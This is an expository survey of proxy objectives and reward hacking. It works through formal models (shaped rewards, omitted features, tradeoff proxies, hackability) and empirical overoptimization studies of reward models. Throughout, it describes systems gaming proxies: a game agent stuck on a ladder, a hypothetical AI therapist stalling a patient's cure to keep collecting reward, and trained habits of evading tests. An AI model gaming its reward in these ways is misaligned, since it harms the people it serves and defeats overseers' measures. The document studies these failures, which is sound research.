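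The model has three states, which can be illustrated by a machine that runs a medical laboratory. The laboratory usually does background research, which earns nothing. Occasionally it can run a trial, which costs 1 per step. Finishing a trial produces a cure worth M, after which the laboratory returns to background research. At each step the machine chooses whether to stay or move on. Moving on from background research succeeds only with a small probability ε, while moving on from a trial always succeeds.

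Suppose ε is 1/98 and M is 100. If the machine always tries to move on, it spends on average 98 steps on research, one on the trial and one on the cure. It earns 100 − 1 = 99 every 100 steps, or 0.99 per step, which is the best it can do. Now suppose the designer encourages trials by rewarding each step of a trial with 5 instead of −1. A machine that prolongs one trial indefinitely gets 5 per step, while one that finishes its trials gets 105 every 100 steps, or 1.05 per step. So the machine never finishes a trial, and the true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible. Any reward above about 1.01 for each step of a trial would have the same effect, even though a cure is worth 100.

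Marklund and colleagues describe such a proxy as a mixture of the reward of a state and its value, in the reinforcement learning sense of the further reward it leads to:

c × proxy + k = (1 − β) × reward + β × value

The constants c and k only change the scale and the zero point. β measures how far the designer has treated means as ends. In the laboratory, a β of just over 2 per cent is enough to make the machine prolong the trial for ever. Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens for any fixed β above zero if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

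The mixture also arises when a machine learns its reward from people's choices. People prefer a step that starts a trial because trials lead to cures, but a common learning method assumes they choose only by the rewards collected along the way. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons of single steps, this method learns the value of each state instead of its reward, so β is 1. With ε at 1 in 98, the machine then gets stuck whenever M is above about 1.01, which includes nearly every case where a trial is worth running, since that requires M to be above 1.

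The results about getting stuck apply only to the three-state model, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever a valuable goal can't be reached often and a step towards it can be repeated easily. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. A system trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. The therapist first asks the patient to resist washing for a minute, then for longer periods. If it were rewarded for each success, it might keep asking for one minute, because a cured patient leaves and the rewards stop.

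In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a way to reward progress safely. The designer rewards changes in progress, so the laboratory would get 5 for starting a trial, nothing for staying in it and −5 for leaving it. The bonuses cancel over each cycle, and prolonging a trial adds no reward. But the designer has to know which part of the reward is a bonus, and a reward learned from human choices is usually a single number that mixes means and ends.

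### Writing down combinations

The number of possible outcomes is another reason for simplicity. Suppose a designer describes a patient's situation with 30 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether she is in pain and whether she can live at home. These can combine in 2³⁰ ways, or about 1.07 billion. A table with a separate value for each combination could represent any true value function over these attributes, but filling it in at a minute per entry would take nearly 18 million hours. An additive function needs only 30 weights:

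value = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀x₃₀

Each x is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Letting every pair of attributes interact adds 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 weights, and letting every group of three interact adds another 4,060.

An additive function is exactly right only if each attribute changes the total value by the same amount, whatever the other attributes are. A stairlift alone might be worth 4 to a patient and a ground-floor flat alone might be worth 6. The stairlift is useless in the flat, so the two together are worth 6, but the additive function scores them at 10. An extra term that subtracts 4 when she has both would correct the error.

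A designer can test this condition by asking which of two coin-toss gambles is better for the patient. In the first, heads gives her both the stairlift and the flat, and tails gives her neither. In the second, heads gives her only the stairlift, and tails only the flat. An additive function rates both gambles at (4 + 6) / 2 = 5, but the patient should prefer the second, because the first is worth only (6 + 0) / 2 = 3 to her. Asking one such question for each pair of attributes takes 435 questions and would still miss interactions that appear only when a third attribute changes.

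Shannon's formula mostly adds up the values of the pieces, which he gave with the qualification “other things being equal (!)”. But it also includes a few interactions that chess players already knew about, such as the penalty for doubled pawns, which applies to two pawns on the same file and not to either pawn alone. This compromise takes much less work than estimating a weight for every pair. It works less well for human values if the important interactions involve many attributes at once. If a life had value only when all 30 attributes were present, the true function could be stated in one sentence, but no set of single and pairwise weights could reproduce it.

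### Reaching agreement on many objectives

Someone has to choose the weights even when a function has only a few, and the people concerned may start with different opinions. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) studies how much communication is needed to reach agreement. In his framework, N agents, both people and machines, must agree on M objectives. Each objective is a function that gives every possible state a number from 0 to 1, and D is the number of states. The agents start with different beliefs about which state is actual. They exchange messages until, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε, with a probability of failure below δ.

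Nayebi proves that in the worst case, any method of reaching agreement needs at least this much communication, up to a constant factor:

bits ≥ constant × M × N² × log(1/ε)

Doubling the number of objectives doubles the number of bits needed, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. The bound holds even if the agents reason perfectly and have unlimited computing power.

He also describes a procedure that always succeeds. The agents announce their expected scores in turn, and each announcement lets the others rule out some states. This continues until their beliefs are compatible with a shared starting point, which takes at most about N²D messages per objective. They then reason from that shared starting point and go on exchanging estimates until these are close enough. The total is at most:

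messages ≤ constant × (M × N² × D + M³ × N⁷ / (ε²δ²))

The result is the same if the agents announce only "high", "medium" or "low" instead of exact numbers.

Nayebi describes the upper and lower bounds as closely matched for a broad class of procedures, but the match leaves out the second term, which can be enormous. Ignoring constants, with ten objectives, ten agents, 1,000 states and both tolerances at 0.1, the first term is a million and the second is 100 trillion. His upper bounds are much higher for agents with limited computing power. In one example with two agents and a single objective, the number of steps exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. However, that figure is for one procedure in which the agents imitate perfect reasoners, and it doesn't show that agreement has to take so many steps.

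His main conclusion is that encoding all human values is intractable, and that designers should settle on a small set of objectives or rank them by priority. He also recommends delegating some decisions and specifying objectives gradually. The lower bound supports this advice less strongly than "intractable" suggests. For a million objectives, one person, one machine and an ε of 0.01, the bound is about 27 million bits if the constant is 1. A computer can send that in a second. A person answering yes-or-no questions at five seconds each would need about 37,000 hours to supply it. That is a serious amount of human time, but it becomes astronomical only if the number of objectives does too, for example if every state of the world needs its own objective.

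The bound is also a worst case, in which agreement on one objective doesn't help with the others. If a million objectives followed from twenty principles, people could agree on the principles and work out the rest. All the agents in Nayebi's framework also apply the same function to a given state, so their disagreements come from different beliefs. The framework doesn't directly cover two people who know all the facts and still rate an outcome differently. Dropping objectives reduces communication, but it also turns the function into a subset proxy, which adds regret, so it is worthwhile only if the reduction outweighs the added regret.

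### The alignment trilemma

*Position* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that no system using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can be representative, tractable and robust at the same time, which it calls the alignment trilemma. RLHF is the common method of training a language model against a reward model built from people's choices. A system is representative if its estimate of how much people value its behaviour is within ε of the population's average. It is tractable if the data and computation it needs grow polynomially with the problem's size, for instance as its square, rather than exponentially. It is robust if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average value stays above an acceptable minimum despite a disturbance such as corrupted data.

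Sahoo and colleagues claim in their abstract to have proved that achieving an ε below 0.01 and a δ below 0.001 for a global population requires a number of operations that grows like 2^d, where d is the number of dimensions of context. They state a formula for this in the main text but don't derive it. They label the trilemma itself an informal statement, and in their limitations section they describe their results as "complexity sketches" that rely on worst-case reasoning. We should therefore treat the trilemma as a conjecture.

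Their definitions also seem too weak to imply it. Representativeness concerns only an average, which can be estimated from a fairly small sample. If everyone rates a system between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 18,400 randomly chosen people are enough to estimate the average within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, whatever the size of the population. Sahoo and colleagues say that true global representation takes 10 million to 100 million samples. That may be so, but only if true representation means more than their definition requires. Under that definition, a system that half the population rates 1 and the other half rates 0 is perfectly representative if its estimate is 0.5.

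The paper's claim about robustness has a similar problem. The text describes worst-case disturbances, but the formula allows failure in a fraction δ of randomly drawn ones. If a system passes about 3,000 random tests without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than one time in a thousand. Finding a system that passes could still be very hard, but the paper doesn't show that it takes exponential time. An exponential number of contexts doesn't prove this, because an additive function over 30 yes-or-no attributes covers about a billion combinations with 30 weights. The formula also has n in the denominator, and elsewhere in the paper n is the size of the population. If n means the same thing in the formula, the bound falls as the population grows, the opposite of what Sahoo and colleagues argue.

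Sahoo and colleagues cite some evidence that is stronger than their own theorem. They report that Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proved in 2024 that a single reward can't represent a sufficiently diverse set of preferences. If half the users want short answers and half want long ones, a single score that ignores who is asking can't match both groups' preferences. Sahoo and colleagues also say that developers usually collect only 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons from similar groups of people, and that this leaves an error ε above 0.3 across cultures. They don't measure that error, and they acknowledge that they haven't tested where current systems fall. Their practical advice, which resembles Nayebi's, is to choose a core of perhaps 30 values, such as human rights, instead of trying to represent a million dimensions of cultural preference.

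### Checking the objective

Somebody should check an objective before a machine maximises it, and a short formula is usually easier to check. In his formula for scoring chess positions, Shannon gave the king a value of 200 so that no other advantage could outweigh checkmate. An auditor can confirm this in about a minute. Besides its king, one side can have at most nine queens, two rooks, two bishops and two knights, worth 103 points in total. Each legal move adds a tenth of a point, so it would take 970 moves to make up the remaining 97 points, and no chess position has nearly that many.

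An auditor can't check a reward model with a billion parameters in this way, because hardly any of the parameters mean anything to a person individually. The usual alternative is to test the model on examples. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding an error that occurs once in a million cases, the auditor must check about three million random cases, which takes 50,000 hours at a minute each. Nayebi proves a related result for agents that learn about each other by random sampling, and concludes that oversight should concentrate on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous. He also concludes that "reward hacking", in which a system exploits errors in its reward, is inevitable in large state spaces. This second conclusion goes further than the sampling result, which shows that random checks can miss rare states but not that a system will find and exploit them.

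With an additive function, the auditor can directly identify the outcome that a strong optimiser would aim for. This outcome has every attribute with a positive weight and none with a negative weight, or comes as close to that as possible. The auditor can describe it to the people concerned and ask whether they would want it. Pairwise interactions make the top outcome harder to find, though a computer can still try all billion or so combinations of 30 attributes. With a reward model that scores pages of text, there are too many possible pages to try, so the auditor can't be sure that a search has found the highest-scoring one.

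A short description doesn't help much if a complicated system has to interpret it. The written principles that some developers give to language models take only a few minutes to read, but an auditor still has to test how the model applies them. A short description helps most clearly when the words or numbers on the page are the whole objective. Van Roy retells the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found that this included his food and his daughter. Anyone who read the wish beforehand could have asked whether it covered food. If the same mistake were somewhere in a billion parameters, an auditor would find it only by testing a case that involved touching food.

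## What maximising a simplified function does to the value it stands for

King Midas wished for gold without accounting for food. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) uses a mathematical model to find out when such omissions do harm. It gives conditions under which maximising any proxy that leaves out part of what people value, even a single feature, eventually makes the outcome arbitrarily bad.

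### Why omitted features fall to their minimum

Neth took from this model the idea of describing the state of the world as a list of features. True value rises whenever one feature rises and the rest stay the same. Each feature has a lower bound, and raising any feature uses more of a limited resource, so the machine can't raise them all indefinitely. The proxy rises with some of the features and doesn't depend on the others. The machine changes the world gradually, along any path through states that the resource allows, until the proxy is as high as it can go.

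Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true value is the sum of these four quantities. The squares of the quantities can add up to at most 100, which represents the limits of users' attention and of space on the page. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers settle on a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement.

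Suppose the site starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. The squares add up to 100 and the true value is 16. As the machine raises revenue and engagement at the expense of the other two, the true value at first rises, reaching 20 if all four features are at 5. It is back to 16 when revenue and engagement are at 7 and the other two are at 1. But the proxy is still rising at that point, so the machine keeps raising revenue and engagement.

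The machine might next reduce diversity from 1 to 0. This doesn't lower the proxy score, which ignores diversity, and it frees one of the 100 units to raise revenue from 7 to √50, or about 7.07. The proxy goes up by 0.07 and true value goes down by 0.93. The machine would make the exchange even if true value fell by more, because only the gain affects the proxy. An exchange like this is possible whenever an omitted feature is above its lower bound, so no such state can have the highest proxy score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell conclude that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted feature in that state is at its lower bound. If the lower bounds are zero, the site ends with revenue and engagement at 7.07, no diversity or well-being, and a true value of 14.14.

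### When the result is worse than the start

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that minimising the omitted features isn't always harmful. Their main theorem concerns a condition that Neth calls Compactness. For any level of true value, however low, there is a set of all the states that satisfy the resource constraint and are worth at least that much, ignoring the lower bounds. Compactness requires this set to include its boundary and not to stretch to infinity in any direction. Roughly, if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or worse than the chosen level.

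According to the theorem, Compactness holds if and only if, for any subset proxy and any level of true value, the machine ends up at or below that level, provided the lower bound of an omitted feature is low enough.

This result follows from Compactness. Suppose the chosen level is −1,000. Because the set of states worth at least −1,000 is compact, one of them has the highest proxy score. Starting from that state, the machine can lower an omitted feature a little further, if the lower bound allows, and use the freed resource to raise a feature that the proxy counts. The new state is still possible but has a higher proxy score than any state in the set, so it must be worth less than −1,000. A machine that keeps raising the proxy will therefore leave the set permanently.

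Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also explain what kind of world satisfies the condition. They define the *sensitivity* of a feature as the true value gained per unit of the resource when a little more is spent on that feature. Compactness holds if every feature's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the feature grows and two technical conditions on how value and cost add up are met. Such diminishing returns are common. For instance, the tenth advertisement on a page probably brings in less than the first.

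They present the website as an instance of the theorem, but it doesn't quite meet the assumptions. The square of a negative number is positive, so pushing diversity down to −3 would use up the resource instead of freeing it. Going below zero therefore doesn't help maximise the proxy, and true value never ends below 14.14. Whether the website loses value depends on how much it had at the start, and a site that began with all four features at 3, worth 12, would gain from the same proxy.

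### Neth's example

Neth uses a smaller example to examine the theorem. The two features are happiness, x, and beauty, y. True value is x + y, neither feature can fall below zero, and the resource constraint is:

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

The best state has both features at about 3.32 and is worth 6.64. Suppose beauty, y, is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. The machine then raises x to about 4.25 and lets y fall to zero. The true value of that state is 4.25, which gives a regret of 2.40.

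An agent that starts at (3, 3), where the true value is 6, loses 1.75. An agent that starts at (2, 2), where the true value is 4, gains 0.25, even though it uses the same proxy and ends in the same state. The table gives the highest happiness available at each level of beauty. Its last two rows would be possible only if beauty could fall below zero.

| Beauty (y) | Highest possible happiness (x) | True value |
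|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |

Reducing beauty from 3 to 2 raises happiness by 0.42 units, while reducing it from 0 to −10 raises happiness by only 0.07. The machine would make both exchanges. By the theorem, a low enough lower bound could make the outcome arbitrarily bad. A lower bound of −0.27 would be enough to make the agent that starts at (2, 2) lose as well.

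Neth's first criticism is that Compactness is too weak to explain proxy failure. In the example, where the lower bound is zero, Compactness holds, yet the agent that starts at (2, 2) is better off. The theorem describes what would happen if features could fall far enough, but in practice they may not be able to.

Neth also argues that Compactness is too strong, because it excludes every true value function with a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose we replace x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which squeezes all the values between 0 and 1 without changing how the states rank. The agent still ends at (4.25, 0), and anyone who preferred (3, 3) before still prefers it. But every state is now worth more than 0, so the set of states worth at least 0 includes ones with beauty at minus a billion. That set is unbounded, so Compactness fails. Value functions without a limit also cause problems in decisions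 under uncertainty.

### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two conditions to replace Compactness. *Minimal Balance* holds if every state with the highest possible true value has at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy minimises all the omitted features, so under this condition it can't lead to a state with the highest true value, and the regret must be positive. Neth's example satisfies the condition because beauty is 3.32 in the best state, which is above its minimum.

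The condition can fail. Suppose the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, with both features at least zero, true value is x + 2y and the proxy is y. The machine chooses (0, 5), which is worth 10, the most the constraint allows. The omitted feature, x, is at its minimum, but no true value is lost because a unit of y is always worth twice as much as a unit of x.

The *Actual Balance* condition compares the outcome with the status quo instead of the best state. It holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. When it holds, maximising the proxy eventually makes things worse than they were. The condition holds for the agent at (3, 3), because no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but it fails for the agent at (2, 2).

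Neither condition requires exact measurements of value. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance depends only on which states are better than others. This ranking can be incomplete, so Actual Balance can still apply if some values are incommensurable.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. It says that any state with the omitted features at their minimum is worse than the present one, so once we know that those features will end at their minimum, it follows immediately that the outcome will be worse. The condition is still useful for judging a real proxy, because we can ask whether the proxy omits anything whose complete loss nothing could make up for. In Neth's example, a university department maximises its number of publications. The significance of the papers is plausibly such an omission, because no number of worthless papers would make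 up for losing it. The condition is harder to satisfy when the status quo is bad. For example, a department that had published nothing for ten years might well gain from maximising its number of publications.

Neth also points out that the argument about omitted features applies to correlated proxies. The argument requires the proxy to rise with the features it counts, but doesn't require true value to rise with them. For example, a restaurateur who maximises the length of his queue will eventually move money from the kitchen to paying people to stand outside. The correlation between queues and good food disappears because they compete for the same money.

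These results all concern the long run, and Neth acknowledges that they don't show how quickly the trouble arrives. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) has a theorem about what happens before then. It states that, under very general conditions, true reward has at most one turning point as optimisation of the proxy gets stronger, so there is at most one peak at which to stop. The paper's only assumption about true reward is that it is bounded, which can't be enough. Suppose most answers are good, rarer ones with higher proxy scores are bad, even rarer ones with still higher scores are good, and the rarest, with the highest scores, are bad. As optimisation gets stronger, the machine picks mainly from each group in turn, so true reward falls, rises and falls again. It is safer to expect a single turning point if true value changes direction at most once as the proxy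 score rises.

### Proxies that count everything

An objective can rise with every relevant feature and still exchange the features at the wrong rates. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study such objectives, called tradeoff proxies, in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. Maximising a tradeoff proxy always leads to the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states in which no feature can rise unless another falls, because anywhere else the machine could raise one feature without lowering another. But it may lead to any part of the frontier. Cross and colleagues prove that if the set of possible states is bounded, the worst tradeoff proxy leads to the worst state on the frontier.

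In Neth's example the frontier is the curve from (0, 4.25) to (4.25, 0), and its worst points are the two ends. So a proxy that counts both happiness and beauty can do exactly as badly as one that ignores beauty, but only if its weights are very wrong. The table shows the result of maximising wx + y for several values of w, where the correct value is 1.

| Weight on happiness (w) | State chosen | True value | Regret |
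|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3.32, 3.32) | 6.64 | 0 |
| 2 | (3.74, 2.74) | 6.47 | 0.17 |
| 5 | (4.06, 1.74) | 5.80 | 0.85 |
| 20 | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 | 2.40 |

Doubling the weight on happiness loses less than 3 per cent of the best possible value, and beauty doesn't reach zero until the weight is 19 times too large. If beauty could fall to −10, the frontier would include a state worth −5.68, but a weighted sum would choose it only if w were above 20,000. The theorem applies to such proxies because it covers every function that increases with both features.

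Errors in the weights matter more when the frontier is straight. Suppose the constraint is a + b ≤ 10, with neither feature below zero. True value is 2a + b and the proxy is a + 2b, a pair of functions that Cross and colleagues use as an illustration. The machine chooses (0, 10), which has a true value of 10, when (10, 0) would have had a true value of 20. It gives up a entirely because each further unit of b always requires giving up the same amount of a. On a curved frontier, each further unit of b would require giving up more of a, which would eventually stop a machine whose weights were only slightly wrong.

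Cross and colleagues also describe a machine that buys ingredients and prepares meals for a restaurant. Its objective includes the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate figures for both. Even so, a proxy that rises with both can be highest when the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is at its minimum. Accurate measurement doesn't help, because the error is in how the proxy weighs extra meals against dissatisfied customers.

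Still, including every feature provides some protection. A tradeoff proxy can lead to the worst possible state only if that state is on the frontier. In Neth's example the worst state is (0, 0), and no tradeoff proxy leads there, because raising either feature improves the score. Cross and colleagues give a rhombus-shaped set of states in which the worst state is on the frontier, but they regard such shapes as unnatural.

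### An almost perfect proxy

Cross and colleagues also model designers who test the proxy's accuracy instead of reasoning about its weights. The possible states are the points of a box with any number of dimensions, and both the true value function and the proxy are continuous and range from 0 to 1. The designers choose a tolerance α and an error rate β, and accept a proxy only if the chance that it is wrong by more than α at a randomly sampled state is less than β. However small α and β are, and whatever the true value function is, some proxy passes the test and leads to the worst possible state under strong enough optimisation.

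The proof builds such a proxy from a copy of the true value function, trimmed at the top and bottom by no more than half of α. The trimmed copy is within the tolerance everywhere and never reaches 1. The proof then adds a thin spike that rises to 1 at the worst state, and another that drops to 0 elsewhere, only because the proxy has to cover the full range. The spikes are thin enough that the chance of sampling a state inside one is below β. Only the worst state has a proxy score of 1, so a strong enough optimiser ends up arbitrarily close to it, and true value falls to 0.

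A similar result holds if the number of states is finite. If people regard no state as perfect, a single error can be catastrophic, so the test has to guarantee that the proxy is right about every state. Cross and colleagues illustrate this with a railway junction that has two switches and therefore four settings. Three settings have true values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains collide, has a value of 0. A proxy that gives the fourth setting a score of 1 and is right about the others is wrong about only a quarter of the settings, but maximising it selects the collision. With 30 switches, a proxy with one such error would be wrong about only one setting in a billion.

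The risk is lower if many states are perfect. If the true value function takes at least three different values, a proxy that is certain to lead to the worst state must be wrong about every perfect state and at least one other. So if a tenth of all states were perfect, a proxy that was wrong about at most a tenth of all states could not guarantee the worst outcome. It might still give a bad state the same top score as a perfect one, and the outcome would then depend on how the machine chose between them.

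Cross and colleagues note that they have proved only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. They call the proxy with the spike unnatural, and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating the risk would require knowing how likely training is to produce each proxy. There is evidence that machine learning favours simple functions, but a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and the choice of language can give a proxy almost any probability. The lower bound on information in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* concerns average performance, but only because that paper assumes a probability distribution over true reward functions. The risk also depends on how rare very large errors are. *Take Goodhart Seriously* describes how heavier-tailed errors can turn optimisation from useless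 to harmful.

A drawing makes the spike look more contrived than it would be in practice. In a box with 100 dimensions and sides of length 1, a ball of radius 0.1 takes up less than one part in 10¹³⁹ of the volume. An error that rose and fell quite gently across that ball would almost never appear in a uniform random sample. So the spike's strange shape shouldn't reassure us much, though this isn't evidence that training produces such errors.

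### Proxies that can never mislead

A designer could ask for a stronger guarantee, that raising the proxy will never lower true value. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, investigate when this is possible in reinforcement learning. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the expected total reward from following it. Two reward functions are *hackable* if some change of policy raises the value under one and lowers it under the other, and *unhackable* otherwise.

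Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is unhackable, as long as the robot cleans each room completely or not at all, because the omitted kitchen is worth no more than either room the proxy counts. Getting the weights wrong can also be harmless. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives each of them 1 is unhackable. But if the kitchen is worth 3, that proxy scores cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone, although the two rooms together are worth only 2.5.

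The proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom becomes hackable when the robot can act at random. Suppose the robot cleans each room with a probability of one half. Raising the attic's probability by 0.1 and lowering the kitchen's by 0.2 increases the proxy's value by 0.1 but reduces the true value by 0.1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if all random policies are allowed, the only unhackable proxies are constant ones, which rank no policy above another, and ones that rank every policy in the same order as the true reward. (Their abstract mentions only the constant ones, but the theorem covers both.) A policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. The reward function supplies the weights. So unless two reward functions rank the policies identically or one is constant, a small change in these frequencies can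 raise the value under one and lower it under the other.

The same geometry helps to explain why true reward can rise before it falls. According to *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, the policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction through it. If the proxy's direction is less than 90 degrees from the true one, following the proxy almost always raises true reward at first. But when the path reaches a face, it has to turn along it, and true reward may fall in the new direction. In the paper's simulations, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of cases.

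Skalse and colleagues prove that if the robot is limited to a finite list of policies, such as those that never act at random, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding that the policies' frequencies must not all lie on one straight line. With only two policies, for example, a proxy can only rank them correctly, reverse them or tie them, and none of these satisfies the theorem. Limiting the robot to policies that score nearly as well as possible, or to policies that are almost free of randomness, doesn't produce a useful unhackable proxy, because both sets still leave room for small adjustments in every direction.

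To find such a proxy, the proof gradually changes the true reward function until two policies that differed in value are tied. This method is of limited use to a designer, who would already need to know the true reward function, and the proxy may be no shorter or easier to compute. The proxy may also be able to ignore very few differences between policies. Skalse and colleagues examined an environment with two situations and two actions in each, and so four deterministic policies. A reward function could tie two of these policies, but any function that tied three tied all four.

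They infer that a reward function for a narrow task will always be hackable with respect to broader human values. But they also say their definition is arguably too strict, since a hackable proxy can still be worth using. A cleaning robot that maximises the reward for the attic and bedroom cleans at least two of the three rooms, which may be much better than having no robot. The definition also counts cases in which a robot does something valuable but scores low on the proxy. A robot learning to wash dishes would get no reward for solving climate change, but there is no need to worry that it will solve it by accident and then be trained to stop.

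Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan use a less strict definition in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025). They start with a proxy that is correlated with the true reward under a *base policy*, an ordinary, trusted way of acting. The proxy is hackable only if maximising it gives a lower true reward than the base policy does. This resembles Neth's comparison with the status quo. A new robot that always cleans the attic and bedroom but never the kitchen is an improvement if the owner's old robot cleaned each room 60 per cent of the time, for a true value of 1.8. It is worse if the old robot managed 90 per cent, for a true value of 2.7.

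### Assumptions behind the results

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument requires the omitted features to compete with the counted ones. Real features sometimes improve together, as when someone who walks more each day probably lowers her blood pressure too. In the model, features can rise together only while some of the resource is left over. The assumption that they compete becomes more realistic as optimisation pressure increases, because a person who walked for twenty hours a day would have too little time to sleep.

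The argument also holds only if the machine is free to change what the proxy omits. If the machine must keep the omitted features at their current levels, and the proxy equals true value when those features are fixed, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true value. In Neth's example, an agent that started at (3, 3) and had to keep beauty at 3 would reach a true value of 6.58, very close to the maximum of 6.64. An agent that started at (2, 2) and had to keep beauty at 2 would reach 6.

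The results about fixed proxies also don't apply if the designer keeps changing the proxy. At (4, 2), a little more of the resource adds four times as much true value when it goes to beauty as when it goes to happiness. A designer who noticed this could switch the proxy to beauty, and switch again before the agent went too far the other way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such a procedure reaches the best state if the proxy always contains the most and least sensitive features and the agent holds the others constant. Neth objects that someone would have to measure every feature and its effect on true value, and the difficulty of doing that was the reason for using a proxy. A feature that nobody can measure is also hard to hold constant.

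The theorems about subset and tradeoff proxies describe what happens as optimisation approaches its limit. Cross and colleagues suggest designs that stop short of that limit, such as quantilizers, which choose at random from a top fraction of the options. Neth's example illustrates how much stopping short could matter. Suppose the agent that starts at (3, 3) moves along the frontier, always getting as much happiness as it can for the beauty it gives up. When it reaches (4, 2), it has achieved 80 per cent of the total increase in the proxy and true value is 6, the same as at the start, so the whole net loss comes from the last 20 per cent of the increase.

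## What happened when systems were trained and tested on simple measures

Experiments can measure how soon a real system will go wrong, which the theorems on proxy failure don't predict. This works if the researchers know the true value function, or choose one and treat it as true. Experiments can also help locate the fault. Sometimes the measure gives a bad outcome a high score, and the system produces that outcome. In other cases, training leaves the system with a habit, such as looking for ways round a test, that continues where nothing rewards it or where its instructions forbid it. Correcting the measure removes the first problem, but the habit may remain.

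### Optimising against a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied how true reward changes as a system optimises its answers against a reward model. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimised a language model's answers against one of the smaller models and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

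They tried two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the language model itself. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised answers and the original ones. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a d of about 2.4. These curves fitted the gold scores:

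best-of-n: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α − β × ln d)

The original language model scores 0 on average. Roughly, α represents the early gain and β the later loss. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 in the best-of-n formula, gold reward peaks at 1 when d is 2, which takes about 150 answers, and returns to 0 when d is 4, which takes about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Distance can't be used to compare the two methods, because reinforcement learning moves much further from the original model to achieve the same improvement.

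With larger reward models, the gold score peaked higher and declined more slowly. The constants changed roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so each tenfold increase in size brought a similar improvement. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Making the language model larger had less effect. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Penalizing the model for moving away from its original version had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

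Random error in the proxy can't fully explain the decline in true reward. If the errors were normally distributed, independent of true reward and as variable as it, true reward would keep rising, by half as much as the proxy. Gao and colleagues suspect that the proxy relies on patterns that stop holding under optimisation. For example, longer answers may be better in the training data, but only up to a certain length.

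Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the language model, so the fault shown in the results must lie in the measure and not in anything the model learned. The experiment also leaves out an important source of error, because the gold model only imitates human judgement. People may prefer an answer that merely looks right, and the gold model would score that answer as a success.

### How general the curves are

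Later researchers found the same rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. A quadratic curve fitted about equally well, so the exact formula remains uncertain. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model learned to satisfy written marking criteria for medical answers. Its true score on a different medical test peaked at 31.2 per cent after about 240 training steps and then fell, while its proxy score rose to 72 per cent.

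But an imperfect proxy doesn't have to produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score still ranks the answers correctly, so picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set never does harm. Citing an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, it also lists cases in which true reward falls from the start, or falls and then recovers.

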